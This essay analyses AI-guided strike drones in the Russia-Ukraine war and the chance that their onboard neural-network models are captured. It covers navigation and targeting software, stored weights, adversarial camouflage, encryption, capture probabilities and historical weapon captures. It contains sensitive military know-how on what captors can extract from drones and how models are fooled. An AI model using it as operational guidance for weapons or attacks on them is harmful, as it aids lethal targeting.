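# Designing AI-enabled weapons on the assumption that their models will be captured

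## AI-enabled weapons and what they carry on board

AI-enabled weapons carry a trained neural network and run it on an onboard computer. The best-documented examples are drones used in the war in Ukraine, most of them cheap, single-use aircraft that fly into a target and explode. The neural network, or model, uses camera images to determine where the drone is, what lies ahead of it or which way to steer. Both armies adopted these drones largely because radio jamming, which can cut the link between a pilot and a drone, does not stop a drone that no longer needs that link.

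A weapon with an onboard model carries that model to the enemy along with the explosive. Some drones crash, run out of battery or fail to detonate, and a soldier who picks one up may be holding the computer that ran the model. This counts as a capture if the weapon's condition still lets the enemy study or run the model. Cryptographers have long planned for an equivalent loss. Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a cipher should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Applied as a design rule for weapons, the principle means that a weapon fielded in large numbers should stay useful after the enemy has its model.

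### From launch to impact

Before a Ukrainian long-range drone sets off for an oil refinery several hundred kilometres inside Russia, its crew loads a route and a set of satellite pictures. The route usually has more than 1,000 waypoints, which steer the drone around Russian air defences, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by CSIS, a Washington research institute that interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and manufacturers.

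The drone enters a belt of jamming about 60 km deep at the border. Satellite navigation becomes unreliable there, so the drone has to find its way by camera. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) relays a Ukrainian ministry's account of the method. Software on the drone scans the ground for roads, rivers and the shape of the land and compares them with satellite pictures in its memory. Roughly, the computer keeps a running estimate of the drone's position, takes the stored picture of the area around that point, and shifts the camera image across it to find the best match, which gives the corrected position. The two pictures differ in light, season and viewing angle, which is one reason to use a trained model instead of a plain pixel-by-pixel comparison.

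The second task, target recognition, begins near the refinery. CSIS breaks it into three steps: the software detects something of interest, classifies it (a vehicle, a person, a building), and tracks it from frame to frame. Recognition ranges have grown from 300 metres to an average of about 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in good conditions.

The last task is terminal guidance, automatic steering over the last part of the flight, after the pilot or the software has chosen a target. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv with a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot flies by watching live video from its camera. The pilot picked out a car moving along a dirt road and let go of the control stick when a red flash on the monitor confirmed the lock. The drone then flew itself to the car. The drone's maker, the Ukrainian company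 The Fourth Law, has the onboard computer fly the last 500 metres. In the version the company showed CSIS, one algorithm followed the target, another managed the mechanics of flight, and a separate neural network kept redrawing the target's outline.

Few drones do all of this, and how much a captor can find depends on which of these functions a drone has. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone that reportedly accounts for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian refineries, flew parts of its route autonomously when CSIS studied it, but an operator mostly steered the final approach. The Russian Molniya, a strike drone made of foam and plywood, had very little learned recognition when Bondar (2026) described it in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Once an operator had locked on, its software followed a moving, high-contrast patch in the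 picture without classifying it. That description may already be out of date. The introduction to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an interview on a Ukrainian news site, reports that a Molniya that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July had selected its target with an onboard AI system, a conclusion based on analysis of the debris.

The Russian V2U is an extreme case. The first examples that Ukrainian forces recovered in the summer of 2025 had a modem for the mobile phone network. Those from October and November had no communication equipment, so target search, selection and attack all had to run on board. The approach also appears outside Russia and Ukraine. *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) reports on a Swedish start-up's attack drone that picks targets with a small model and no outside link.

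### Training, weights and small computers

A model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable constants. One can write it as

y = f(x; w)

where x is the camera image as a list of pixel values, y is the output (say, a score for each kind of object and a box around it), f is the architecture, meaning the fixed pattern of additions and multiplications, and w is the weights, the learned numbers. Whoever has the weights and the architecture can run the model.

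Training sets the weights. Developers collect images and label what each one shows. They run the model on the images, measure how far its outputs fall from the labels, and change every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. When the error stops falling after many rounds, they freeze the weights and copy the same file onto every drone in the series, so one captured drone can expose the model used by all the others.

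Nearly all the expense of an onboard model is in training it. According to CSIS, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence had to organise volunteers and private companies to label drone footage before it had a usable dataset. The ministry lets approved manufacturers train on selected parts of that dataset inside a protected environment. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that Enabled Intelligence will use 500,000 hours of such footage to train AI drones. A drone carries only the model's weights and none of the footage, so whoever captures it gets the trained model without gathering the data or paying for the computing.

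Running a trained model takes much less computing power than training it. The Fourth Law's guidance module, a camera and a small computer board with software, costs about $50 to $100. Ukrainian developers favour small models trained on small datasets because cheap chips can run them fast enough. The V2U has a stronger computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin, and reportedly runs YOLOv5, an object-detection network that anyone can download. The standard versions of YOLOv5 have about 2 million to 87 million weights, which at two bytes each take up about 4 to 175 megabytes, small enough to fit on an ordinary memory card.

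### What the drone stores

A drone that does everything described above holds at least five kinds of information.

| Stored item | Its use in flight | What a captor could get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Recognising terrain and targets, following the target | The model's response to any image the captor cares to try |
| Program code | Feeding camera images to the model and turning its outputs into steering | The architecture, and the rules for when the drone attacks |
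| Map imagery | Reference pictures for navigation | The area that the drone could navigate, and the age of the pictures |
| Mission data | Waypoints, target, timing | The plan of one flight, perhaps the habits of the planners |
| Cryptographic keys | Unlocking software, protecting any radio link | Whatever the keys protect |

The design rule covers the weights and as much of the code as a captor needs to run them. Mission data lose most of their value when the flight ends. Map imagery probably takes up most of the storage, but it is seldom secret because it shows ground that the enemy holds or can photograph. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) lists a drive of more than 100 gigabytes among the reported parts of a Russian swarm drone that closely resembles the V2U. A drive that size could hold the largest standard YOLOv5 model hundreds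 of times over. Unlike mission data and map imagery, the weights are the same across the fleet and keep working until the developer replaces them.

Some of what the code would reveal is already public. Ukrainian engineers build on open-source computer vision software to save time and money, and Russia uses YOLOv5 for the same reasons. An enemy who can guess the architecture from a published library lacks only the retrained weights.

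### Adversarial examples

Possession of the weights matters because neural networks can be fooled by small, deliberate changes to their inputs. Suppose a phone app scores a pet photograph 0.95 for "cat" and 0.02 for "dog". Someone who changes every pixel by an amount too small to notice, but in a carefully chosen direction, can often reverse the scores, so that the app labels the picture a dog while any person still sees a cat. The altered picture is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. In the notation above, the attacker looks for a small change d such that f(x + d; w) is wrong where f(x; w) was right.

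An attacker who has the weights can calculate how to adjust each pixel of an image to increase the model's error, using the same mathematics that developers use to adjust the weights to reduce it. This is called a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker knows the model completely, including its weights.

An attacker without access to the model's internals has to mount a black-box attack. If the app is open to the public, the attacker can submit hundreds of slightly different cat pictures and watch how the scores change. Otherwise, the attacker can train or download another pet-sorting model, prepare the altered photograph on that one, and hope that it also fools the app. When an attack prepared on one model succeeds against another, it is said to transfer. This happens because models trained for the same task on similar pictures tend to rely on similar patterns, though an attack that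 works perfectly on the first model may fail on the second.

An attacker on the ground also cannot edit the pixels inside a drone's computer, so they have to change the scene itself with paint, panels or netting. The change has to keep working as the drone comes closer and the angle and light shift. Ordinary decoys are cruder and require no knowledge of any model. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, which can fool human pilots as well as software.

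### Encryption and keys

Encryption scrambles data with a procedure and a key, a short secret that its owner can change without redesigning the system. Anyone with the key can reverse the procedure and recover the data. An enemy who knows the procedure but lacks the key has to guess it, and a common key length of 128 bits allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Ukrainian developers encrypt the AI software on their drones, and CSIS credits this with slowing Russian attempts to build equivalent systems, whereas either side can copy hardware within weeks. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, has a simpler protection, a PIN that the operator must enter before each mission to switch on the targeting function. Encryption is harder to rely on in a weapon that works alone than in a letter or a home hard disk, because the drone's computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model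 at useful speed. At that moment the readable weights, and usually the key, are on board.

### The design question

A good cipher stays secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A drone cannot be divided as cleanly into parts the enemy may know without the weapon losing its value and parts that must stay secret. Its model weights resemble a key in that the developer can change them without changing the airframe, but they are large, take data and testing to produce, and perform the weapon's functions.

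"Losing its value" also covers two separate harms. The enemy may use the captured model to develop a countermeasure, such as a paint pattern that makes the drone miss, and every drone with that model becomes less effective. Or the enemy may copy the model into its own drones, in which case the original works as well as before but is no longer exclusive. Which harm is greater depends on the model's task. Software that matches terrain or steers towards a moving vehicle would be useful to either army. A model that Ukraine trained to find Russian vehicles would be less useful in Russian drones, except against Soviet designs that both sides drive. Russia would gain much more by testing its camouflage against the model.

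### How common these weapons are

CSIS reports that Ukraine's forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about one in 200 of the nearly 2 million drones contracted. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither Ukraine nor Russia had yet used AI drones at scale.

Figures for individual types show how quickly that changed. On the Russian side, Bondar finds basic AI functions in every mass-produced variant of the Molniya, and cites about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the much more expensive Lancet. On the Ukrainian side, the largest known numbers are for drones from the American company Perennial Autonomy. In April, Rozouvan (2026) reported in *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* that a source close to the company had confirmed that Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces had received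 tens of thousands of these drones. The Bumblebee's software identifies possible targets, and a human operator chooses among them.

The same company makes the Hornet, a one-way attack drone with a range of more than 200 km that has flown in Ukraine since spring 2025, according to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*. A defence source said that Ukrainian forces used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to September 2026, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). That is as many as the total number of AI-guided drones Ukraine had planned to buy in 2024. The figure comes from one unnamed source, but RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, also describes Ukraine as using Hornets and similar drones en masse against Russian supply lines.

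These counts do not add up to a total, but ordinary drones still far outnumber AI-guided ones. Ukraine signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias in the first half of 2026, twice the amount of a year earlier, with FPV drones making up the largest share, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026). Its forces recorded 257,264 drone hits in October 2026, up from about 105,800 in January, according to ministry figures reported in Averre's *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (2026). Even if every Hornet had struck its target, the summer's launch rate would account for only slightly more than 1% of the October total. Bumblebees and the guidance modules that Ukrainian firms fit to ordinary FPV drones raise the AI-enabled share by an unknown amount.

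## How likely it is that a fielded model is captured

An army that picks up a fallen enemy drone has not necessarily captured its model. The find can be anything from a burnt circuit board to a computer that still starts, and news reports tend to run these together. Four outcomes are worth separating:

- Wreckage: any part that investigators can identify. The markings on a chip give its maker and type, and so a rough idea of how large a model it could run.
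- A working computer: a board that still starts, or whose memory chips a laboratory can still read. If the developer encrypted the storage, its contents look like random numbers.
- A readable model: a decrypted copy of the weights, with enough code to work out the architecture.
- A runnable model: one that returns an output for any image the enemy chooses.

A model is captured when the enemy has a copy it can read or run. Wreckage alone does not count, nor does a computer that stays locked.

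An enemy who can read a model can usually run it too, since the hardware is on sale. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, says the V2U's computer, the Nvidia Jetson Orin, costs several hundred dollars. An enemy may also be able to run a model that it cannot read. A drone computer that decrypts its own weights at start-up may process any images fed into its camera input, which would allow a black-box attack with unlimited tries. A Russian drone designer claimed in December 2026 to have run simulated missions on a Ukrainian Hornet's computer, according to the state news site Vesti.

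### One capture among many weapons

Let p be the chance that one launched weapon gives the enemy a readable model, and N the number of launched weapons that carry that model. A single weapon escapes capture with probability 1 − p. If the fate of each weapon is independent of the others, all of them escape with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one capture is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The value of p is the product of several probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of drones come down without exploding, that the enemy reaches 10% of those, and that it can read the computer in 20% of the ones it reaches. Then p = 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.001, or 0.1%. With that p, the chance that at least one model is captured is about 1% for 10 weapons and above 99.99% for 10,000.

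| Chance per weapon (p) | 10 weapons | 100 weapons | 1,000 weapons | 10,000 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% | almost 100% |

When p is small, P is close to 1 − e^(−Np), so it depends almost entirely on Np, the expected number of captures. A developer who makes each drone a tenth as likely to be captured but builds ten times as many has about the same risk as before.

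Fleets reach these numbers quickly. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who has inspected recovered V2Us, estimated in May 2025 that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 of them a day (*Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, Long War Journal, 2025). At 40 a day and p = 0.1%, the chance of at least one capture passes 50% on the 18th day and 95% on the 75th.

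### When the weapons share a weakness

The assumption of independence fits encryption poorly. If every drone has the same protection, an enemy who can defeat it on one drone can defeat it on all of them. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the protection holds, so that p is zero, and a 10% chance that it fails, so that p is 1%. The average p is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one capture among 10,000 weapons is about 10%, not the 99.995% in the table.

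So the formula overstates the risk when weapons share an unknown p. P rises steeply at first and then flattens as p increases, so a mixture of very low and fairly high values of p gives a lower P than their average would. The 10% is still uncomfortable for a developer, because in the bad case the enemy collects about 100 readable copies.

The risk rises as the enemy learns. An enemy that has opened a few dozen computers of one type knows where the storage sits and which shortcuts the developer took. Suppose p, the chance that the model is captured from any one drone, is 0.01% for the first 1,000 drones, 0.1% for the next 1,000 and 1% for the 1,000 after that. The chance of at least one capture among the 3,000 is then above 99.99%. If p had stayed at 0.01%, it would have been 26%.

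### What a laboratory can read from damaged storage

Public reporting doesn't give the number of launches to compare with the number of readable models recovered, so p for any real drone remains a guess. There is some laboratory evidence for one of the probabilities that make up p. In *An integrated decision-tree framework for UAV forensic data recovery*, Baibussinov, Abitova and Yesbergenov worked on 43 storage devices from drones, including the civilian DJI Phantom 4. They removed the memory chips from the 23 physically damaged devices and read the chips directly.

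The researchers recovered unencrypted data in 92.3% of cases. The rate was highest for removable memory cards (95%) and lower for chips soldered to the board (85%). They could not recover any encrypted data. Heat also reduced recovery, from 90% for chips that had stayed below 130°C to under 5% for those that had passed about 142°C. That threshold is hard to reconcile with the study's equipment list, which includes a heating station for work at 200 to 480°C.

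The sample is small, and nobody set off a warhead next to these devices. Baibussinov and colleagues expect dust and damp alone to raise the failure rate by 15 to 20% in the field. They also list as limitations the equipment, which costs about $28,000, and the training, which takes more than 120 hours per operator, but both are small demands for an army. An enemy laboratory that has an unencrypted, unburned drive seems likely to read it. The larger uncertainties are whether the drone comes down where the enemy can reach it and whether the chip survives.

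Even damaged copies are useful to the enemy, who can combine them. The recovered drives were about 92% complete on average. If each of three drives has lost a random 8% of its data, any given piece is missing from all three with probability 0.08³, or about 0.05%. Three partial copies can therefore amount to a capture, which is another way in which the weapons are not independent.

### What Ukrainian investigators found

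Wreckage is routinely recovered. Bondar draws on 705 identified AI-relevant components from Russian unmanned systems, including processors, memory and sensors. Much less is public about what investigators have read from them.

The Russian V2U drone shows how much analysts can learn from hardware alone. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate published its description on 9 June 2025, about four months after the drone's first known use in combat. Its specialists had a Jetson Orin on a Chinese carrier board, a 128-gigabyte drive, a downward-pointing laser sensor, and a router with a Ukrainian SIM card. They inferred the drone's functions from these parts, with varying confidence. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine's Sumy Oblast* quotes the directorate as saying that the drone "likely" navigates by comparing camera images with stored terrain photographs.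 The directorate also took the drone's single satellite receiver as a sign that the Russians had given up on satellite navigation.

Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous target search the V2U's key feature (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*), but a parts list cannot establish that. The evidence for swarming is even weaker. Beskrestnov described seven V2Us forming a circle over a village before they attacked, and investigators photographed wings in different colours. Bondar treats the idea that the drones recognise one another by these colours as an inference that nobody can confirm.

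By April 2026 Bondar could also cite an analysis of recovered V2U software, which pointed to cargo versions under development, so someone had read at least part of the code. Bondar adds that a reconnaissance version carries extra batteries instead of a warhead and lands by parachute. If one drifts across the front line, it has no warhead to destroy its computer.

For the Shahed MS001, an upgraded version of the Iranian-designed long-range attack drone, the public evidence covers only the hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* relays a LinkedIn post by a Ukrainian major general, Vladyslav Klochkov. He listed a Jetson Orin, a thermal camera, a jam-resistant satellite antenna and a radio modem, and wrote that the drone identifies several targets and picks the most valuable. An analyst quoted in United24 Media's *Ukraine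 Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* described a more limited use for the same computer, terminal guidance. Code from the drone would probably settle the disagreement, but neither of them published any. Neither account mentions reading the drone's storage, so the MS001 counts as recovered wreckage and perhaps a working computer.

The Molniya is the best-documented case. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes one that struck a Ukrainian facility in early July 2026 with only a camera and a computer on board. Beskrestnov inferred from the missing control antenna that it had flown without a pilot. The New York Times later interviewed air defence officers and forensic specialists who had examined debris from several Molniyas, including the one that killed three people at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station on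 6 July. According to Meduza, a Russian news site in exile that summarised the investigation, officials said the Nvidia computer had no encryption. The specialists looked at the terrain images on it and at code showing which kinds of object the drone was meant to recognise and attack.

DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) explains that readable targeting code is better evidence than earlier finds because it leaves far fewer possibilities. A chip on a board shows only that the drone had the chip. A missing antenna is ambiguous too, since an old-fashioned autopilot can fly to fixed coordinates without a radio, though such a drone would not need a Jetson.

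Investigators believe that an operator sent the drone towards the petrol station and that its software then chose the propane tanks. The drone hit a building first, so they inferred its final choice from the code and the flight path. It is unclear which drone yielded the readable computer. According to Meduza's summary, it came from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while The Insider describes Jetson modules in the wreckage of other Russian drones. The reporters photographed modules in two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was a Jetson Orin.

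None of these accounts mentions the weights or any attempt to run the model. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua writes of "target templates" in the memory, which could mean a list of object names or the trained network itself. But the Molniya had no radio link, so the weights had to be on board, and if the storage was unencrypted, whoever copied the code could very probably have copied them too. The Molniya's model was therefore probably captured. The findings were public by 24 August, less than four months after Russia began test flights of the AI-guided version in May.

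All of this evidence comes from one side in a war. Ukrainian officials have reason to publicise the Western chips they find in Russian weapons, and equally good reason to keep quiet about a captured model while they test camouflage against it, so there have probably been more successful captures than have been published.

### Weapons that are harder to capture

A one-way attack drone is supposed to destroy its own computer. Detonation certainly lowers p, and a fire afterwards may ruin chips that survive the blast, but neither is dependable. Some of the AI-equipped Molniyas at Zaporizhzhia exploded, while others stayed largely intact. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence could date a Jetson Orin from an S-71M cruise missile to March 2025 by its markings, though it is not clear whether that missile's warhead had detonated.

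The chance of a capture rises with the number of drones fielded. To keep it below 10% across 10,000 drones, p would have to be no more than about 1 in 95,000. A fuze that works 99 times in 100 would leave about 100 of them unexploded. If the enemy reached ten of those and their computers had no encryption, it would almost certainly get the model. The explosive in a mass-produced attack drone therefore doesn't justify dropping the assumption of capture.

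Using a weapon only over friendly territory protects its model better. An interceptor that misses an incoming drone above its own country's cities falls among people who will hand it to their own police. If only one in a million ended up with the enemy in readable condition, 10,000 launches would carry about a 1% risk of capture. Assuming capture is too strong for such a weapon as long as it stays there. Capture is more likely if the same interceptor is used near the front line, and the enemy can also seize friendly territory with a depot still on it.

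Deep water similarly protects a torpedo or an underwater drone, because the enemy has to find a small object on the seabed and then raise it. States have done this when the object was valuable enough (the CIA lifted part of a Soviet submarine from about 5,000 metres in 1974), but they are unlikely to do it for a weapon if they expect to find another one on a beach. A weapon that floats when its battery runs out, or that operates in shallow coastal water, gets little of this protection.

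By the formula, a small secret stockpile has a low risk of capture only while p stays low. Weapons that stay in their depot do not count towards N, and fifty weapons at p = 0.1% carry a risk of 5%. But p may rise after the first use, because an enemy who has just seen an unfamiliar weapon will send people out to look for the pieces. At p = 2%, the risk for the same fifty weapons is 64%. If the owner fires the whole stock in one night and uses the model in nothing else, a capture the next morning comes too late to matter. The design of such a weapon can reasonably rely partly on secrecy.

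The formula leaves out theft. A copy of the model sits on the developer's servers and at the factory that loads it into the drones, and perhaps on laptops that crews use for updates. If t is the chance that someone steals one of those copies, and theft is independent of what happens on the battlefield, the total risk becomes

P = 1 − (1 − t)(1 − p)^N

With t = 5%, p = 0.1% and ten weapons, P is about 6%, nearly all of it from theft. With no launches, P is still 5%. A thief gets a cleaner copy of the model than a soldier who recovers a crashed drone, because the stolen copy has no blast damage and may come with the source code and training images. Encryption on the weapon does not prevent this theft. A developer that plans to rely on secrecy for a small fleet, or for interceptors that never leave friendly territory, would often gain more by securing its network than by hardening the drone.

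## What captured weapons have given their captors

An enemy who captures a weapon can copy it, counter it or reuse it. Copying means building more like it. Countering means using knowledge of the weapon to avoid, blind or mislead it. Reuse means firing the captured weapon itself or reading its memory.

A defence against one of these may not protect against the others. A manufacturer can slow copying by using parts that the enemy's industry cannot make, but an enemy who wants to jam a radar only needs its frequency, which can be learned from a captured set even if the set is hard to build. A lock can stop the enemy from reusing a missile, but the enemy can still take it apart and study it. To defeat a countermeasure, the owner has to change the feature the enemy has learned about, for example by moving to another frequency. The best-known captures give rough figures for the exploitation time,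 which is the time between a capture and the resulting copy or countermeasure.

### From Sidewinder to K-13

The Sidewinder is an American air-to-air missile that steers towards the heat of a jet engine. The United States gave it to Taiwan during the crisis of 1958, when Taiwan's F-86 fighters faced Chinese MiG-17s that flew faster and higher. According to Alert 5, a military aviation blog, the missiles arrived on 18 August. On 24 September, four F-86s fired six of them in a battle over Wenzhou, on the Chinese coast, and shot down four MiG-17s. *Freedom's "Flying Snake"* (Young, 2021) dates the first use two days earlier and puts the number of aircraft the missiles shot down at four to six.

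China recovered at least one unexploded Sidewinder missile from the fighting. According to Shen and Xia (2012), it landed without exploding. In the more popular version, it lodged in a MiG-17 whose pilot flew home with it, though accounts differ on whether this happened on 24 or 28 September. Ron Westrum, who wrote a history of the missile, holds instead that the Soviet Union got the plans from Stig Wennerström, a Swedish colonel who spied for Moscow and had negotiated Sweden's purchase of the Sidewinder. The known Soviet accounts mention only the Chinese missile, but both routes could be real, since an intelligence service has little reason to disclose what an agent supplied.

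Soviet advisers in China reported the captured Sidewinder to Moscow, but the Chinese first ignored Moscow's request for the missile and then replied that they were studying it themselves. That reply angered Khrushchev so much that he withdrew an offer of material on the R-12 ballistic missile. When the Chinese handed over the Sidewinder several months later, according to Shen and Xia, they had reassembled it incorrectly and its infrared-sensing element was missing. Khrushchev then broke a promise to deliver a teaching model of an atomic bomb.

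Accounts of the Soviet order to copy the missile also differ. *R-3, R-13M guided missile* (2020), an article on an aviation hobby site, dates it to 13 October 1958, and another account to 28 November. The October date is hard to reconcile with months of Chinese delay, unless Soviet engineers had already examined the missile in China. The later steps are clearer. The missile reference site missilery.info dates the first launches of the copy, the K-13, from a modified MiG-19 to March 1959. A history of the missile on the aviation forum Secret Projects dates its first hit on a pilotless aircraft to 8 December 1959 and the decision to begin production to 2 February 1960, a little over 16 months after the battle.

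The K-13 was only a partial copy of the Sidewinder. Soviet industry could not make the Sidewinder's solid-fuel motor, so the engineers substituted a weaker one. They could not duplicate the heat seeker either, and two institutes competed to design a replacement. The sensing element was missing, which probably made this harder. The missile's range was shorter than they had hoped. But the engineers copied the layout and main dimensions so closely that NATO specialists who later examined captured K-13s could swap parts between the two missiles and still have one that worked. The engineers also learned how simple such a missile could be. Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, later chief engineer at the firm that made the K-13, compared the captured Sidewinder to a university course in missile building.

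China's own copy shows that a captured missile is of little use without the industry to reproduce it. China had the missile before the Soviet Union did, but it finished testing its version, the PL-2, only in 1967, and it worked from K-13 technology that the Soviet Union had supplied in 1962.

The Sidewinder also met better-prepared opponents. Young puts its success rate at around 60% in tests and over the Taiwan Strait, and at 10 to 15% by the end of the American bombing campaign over North Vietnam in 1968. North Vietnamese pilots knew its specifications through Soviet espionage, and they turned hard enough to escape its reach when they saw a launch. But leaked knowledge can explain only part of the drop, because American crews were also firing outside the missile's limits, at low altitude and in humid air, and rough handling had damaged many missiles.

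The Americans kept improving the missile. The AIM-9L, in production from 1976, could hit an aircraft from the front, which the original could not. Over Lebanon in June 1982, Israeli pilots had an 85% kill rate with it, and Young judges that it completely outclassed the K-13s on the Syrian side. Soviet designers had improved the K-13 by then, but they had started from the 1958 model and had to find each later improvement themselves.

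### A copied shape

In December 2011 Iran captured an RQ-170, an American reconnaissance drone with a stealthy flying-wing shape, near the city of Kashmar. Iran said its cyberwarfare unit had taken control of the drone and landed it. American officials disputed this account but later acknowledged losing the drone, and President Obama asked for it back.

Iran has since shown two families of drones modelled on the captured American RQ-170. The Shahed 171 Simorgh is similar in size to the original, while the Shahed Saeqeh is smaller and differs from it substantially. Both first flew in 2014, the Saeqeh in November, so Iran took about three years to exploit the captured drone. It reportedly had ten Saeqehs by 2019 and planned to build 50.

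The outline of a flying wing is the easiest part to copy, since anyone can measure it. It determines how the aircraft flies and helps keep its radar echo weak. The echo also depends on the skin material and on how well the airframe hides the engine. Some of Iran's Saeqeh drones have piston engines, whose propellers reflect radar well. A reconnaissance drone's value also lies largely in its sensors and data links. Photographs of an Iranian flying wing therefore show that Iran copied the shape, but not how well the aircraft performs.

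On 10 February 2018 a drone of this type took off from a base in Syria and crossed into Israeli airspace, where an Israeli helicopter shot it down. Israeli officers described it as fairly advanced and modelled on Western technology, and two months later said that it had carried explosives. Israel had tracked the drone's flight, which is evidence that its shape does not make it fully stealthy. But this was a single flight, and Israel may have known from other sources where to look. A comparison of the radar echoes would settle the matter, but nobody has published one.

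Simpler drones are easier to copy in full. When a weapon is mostly a cheap airframe around commercial parts, copying its shape reproduces much of its performance. Iran captured an American ScanEagle, a small propeller-driven surveillance drone, in December 2012 and unveiled its own version, the Yasir, about ten months later. American engineers developed the LUCAS attack drone by reverse-engineering the Iranian Shahed-136, and the United States had deployed a squadron of them by December 2025.

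The United States had built only 20 to 30 RQ-170s, and it still flew them in its intervention in Venezuela in 2026, more than 14 years after Iran captured one. However, an aircraft that Iran has studied can still be useful against a different opponent.

### The radar from Rotterdam

British bomber crews in 1942 could rarely find a German city at night. H2S, a radar that drew a rough map of the ground below the aircraft, was expected to make this easier. Its main component was the cavity magnetron, a device that produces powerful microwaves and was then a closely held secret.

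The Air Ministry argued for months about whether to fly H2S radar sets containing the magnetron over Germany. The magnetron was a solid block of copper that no practical demolition charge would destroy, and German engineers would understand it at once. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, wanted to use the klystron instead, a fragile glass and metal tube that would reveal much less. In tests, the klystron version could detect a town at 10 miles and the magnetron version at 35. The designers also estimated that Germany would need two years to build a magnetron radar. Churchill released the magnetron in September 1942, and the British fielded H2S expecting to lose a set but relying on that estimate.

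British bombers first used the H2S radar on 30 January 1943, and on the night of 2 February a German night fighter shot down an H2S-equipped Stirling near Rotterdam. Such an early loss was unsurprising, because Bomber Command was losing about 4% of its sorties. At that rate, a force of 13 H2S aircraft, the number on the first raid, would lose one every two nights on average.

German technicians salvaged everything except the display. A working group met at Telefunken in Berlin on 23 February. On 1 March British bombers destroyed the set there, but one of the bombers crashed with a replacement aboard. Its surviving crew confirmed under interrogation that the device scanned the ground. The Germans assembled a set on a Berlin flak tower, added their own display, and saw a clear image of the city.

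They tried several responses, with uneven results:

- Naxos, a receiver that detected H2S transmissions, entered service in September 1943, seven months after the capture. Its crystal detectors were fragile and hard to mass-produce, so Germany still had only a few dozen in the spring of 1944.
- Roderich and Roland, two jammers, had too little power. The Germans abandoned one in 1944 and the other around March 1945.
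- Corner reflectors, metal shapes that return a strong radar echo, put false bright spots on lakes and rivers around Berlin. They had to have very accurate angles and stay in the right place, and both proved difficult.
- The Berlin radar, a German set with a magnetron, reached service in about April 1945, 26 months after the capture. About 25 of them saw use.

Germany took seven months to produce a countermeasure from the captured device and more than two years to produce a copy, which arrived about a month before the German surrender in May 1945. The designers' forecast was good, partly because German industry had stopped its microwave research shortly before the crash.

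It is less clear how much harm Naxos did. Reports of the detector reached the British in the spring of 1944 and set off calls to abandon H2S. Dudley Saward, Bomber Command's liaison officer with the radar teams, found that losses had fallen from 4% to 2% of sorties since Naxos appeared, and suggested that its main value to Germany might be as propaganda. This doesn't prove that Naxos was harmless, because losses might have fallen further without it. The fall coincided with the arrival of Fishpond, an additional display that used H2S to warn crews of approaching fighters. Fishpond also gave crews a reason to leave H2S on despite the risk of detection.

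A captured countermeasure can also be exploited, sometimes much faster than it was developed. In February 1943 Germany captured a set of Monica, the tail-warning radar on British bombers, and took about a year to develop Flensburg, a receiver that homed in on Monica's signals. In July 1944 a German night fighter carrying Flensburg landed at an English airfield by mistake. The British could respond without building anything, by telling crews to switch Monica off.

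### Using the captured item itself

Israel seized K-13 missiles from Egyptian stocks in the Sinai in 1967 and hung some on its Mirage fighters. The pilots had no success with them and preferred their cannons and Israeli-made missiles. An army that reuses captured weapons gets a limited supply of a weapon it did not choose, without the maker's manuals or spare parts. Reuse makes more sense when the captor already has the same equipment, as is often the case with the drones and vehicles that Russia and Ukraine capture from each other.

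The data stored in a captured weapon has a different value from its physical design. In April 2012 an Iranian general announced that his specialists had read the records of the captured RQ-170 drone, and he listed places it had flown over, including Osama bin Laden's house in Pakistan. American officials doubted the claim. If it was true, Iran got information from the drone within about four months of capturing it, long before it flew a copy. Encryption would have protected the records but not the shape of the wing.

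### Weapons held back

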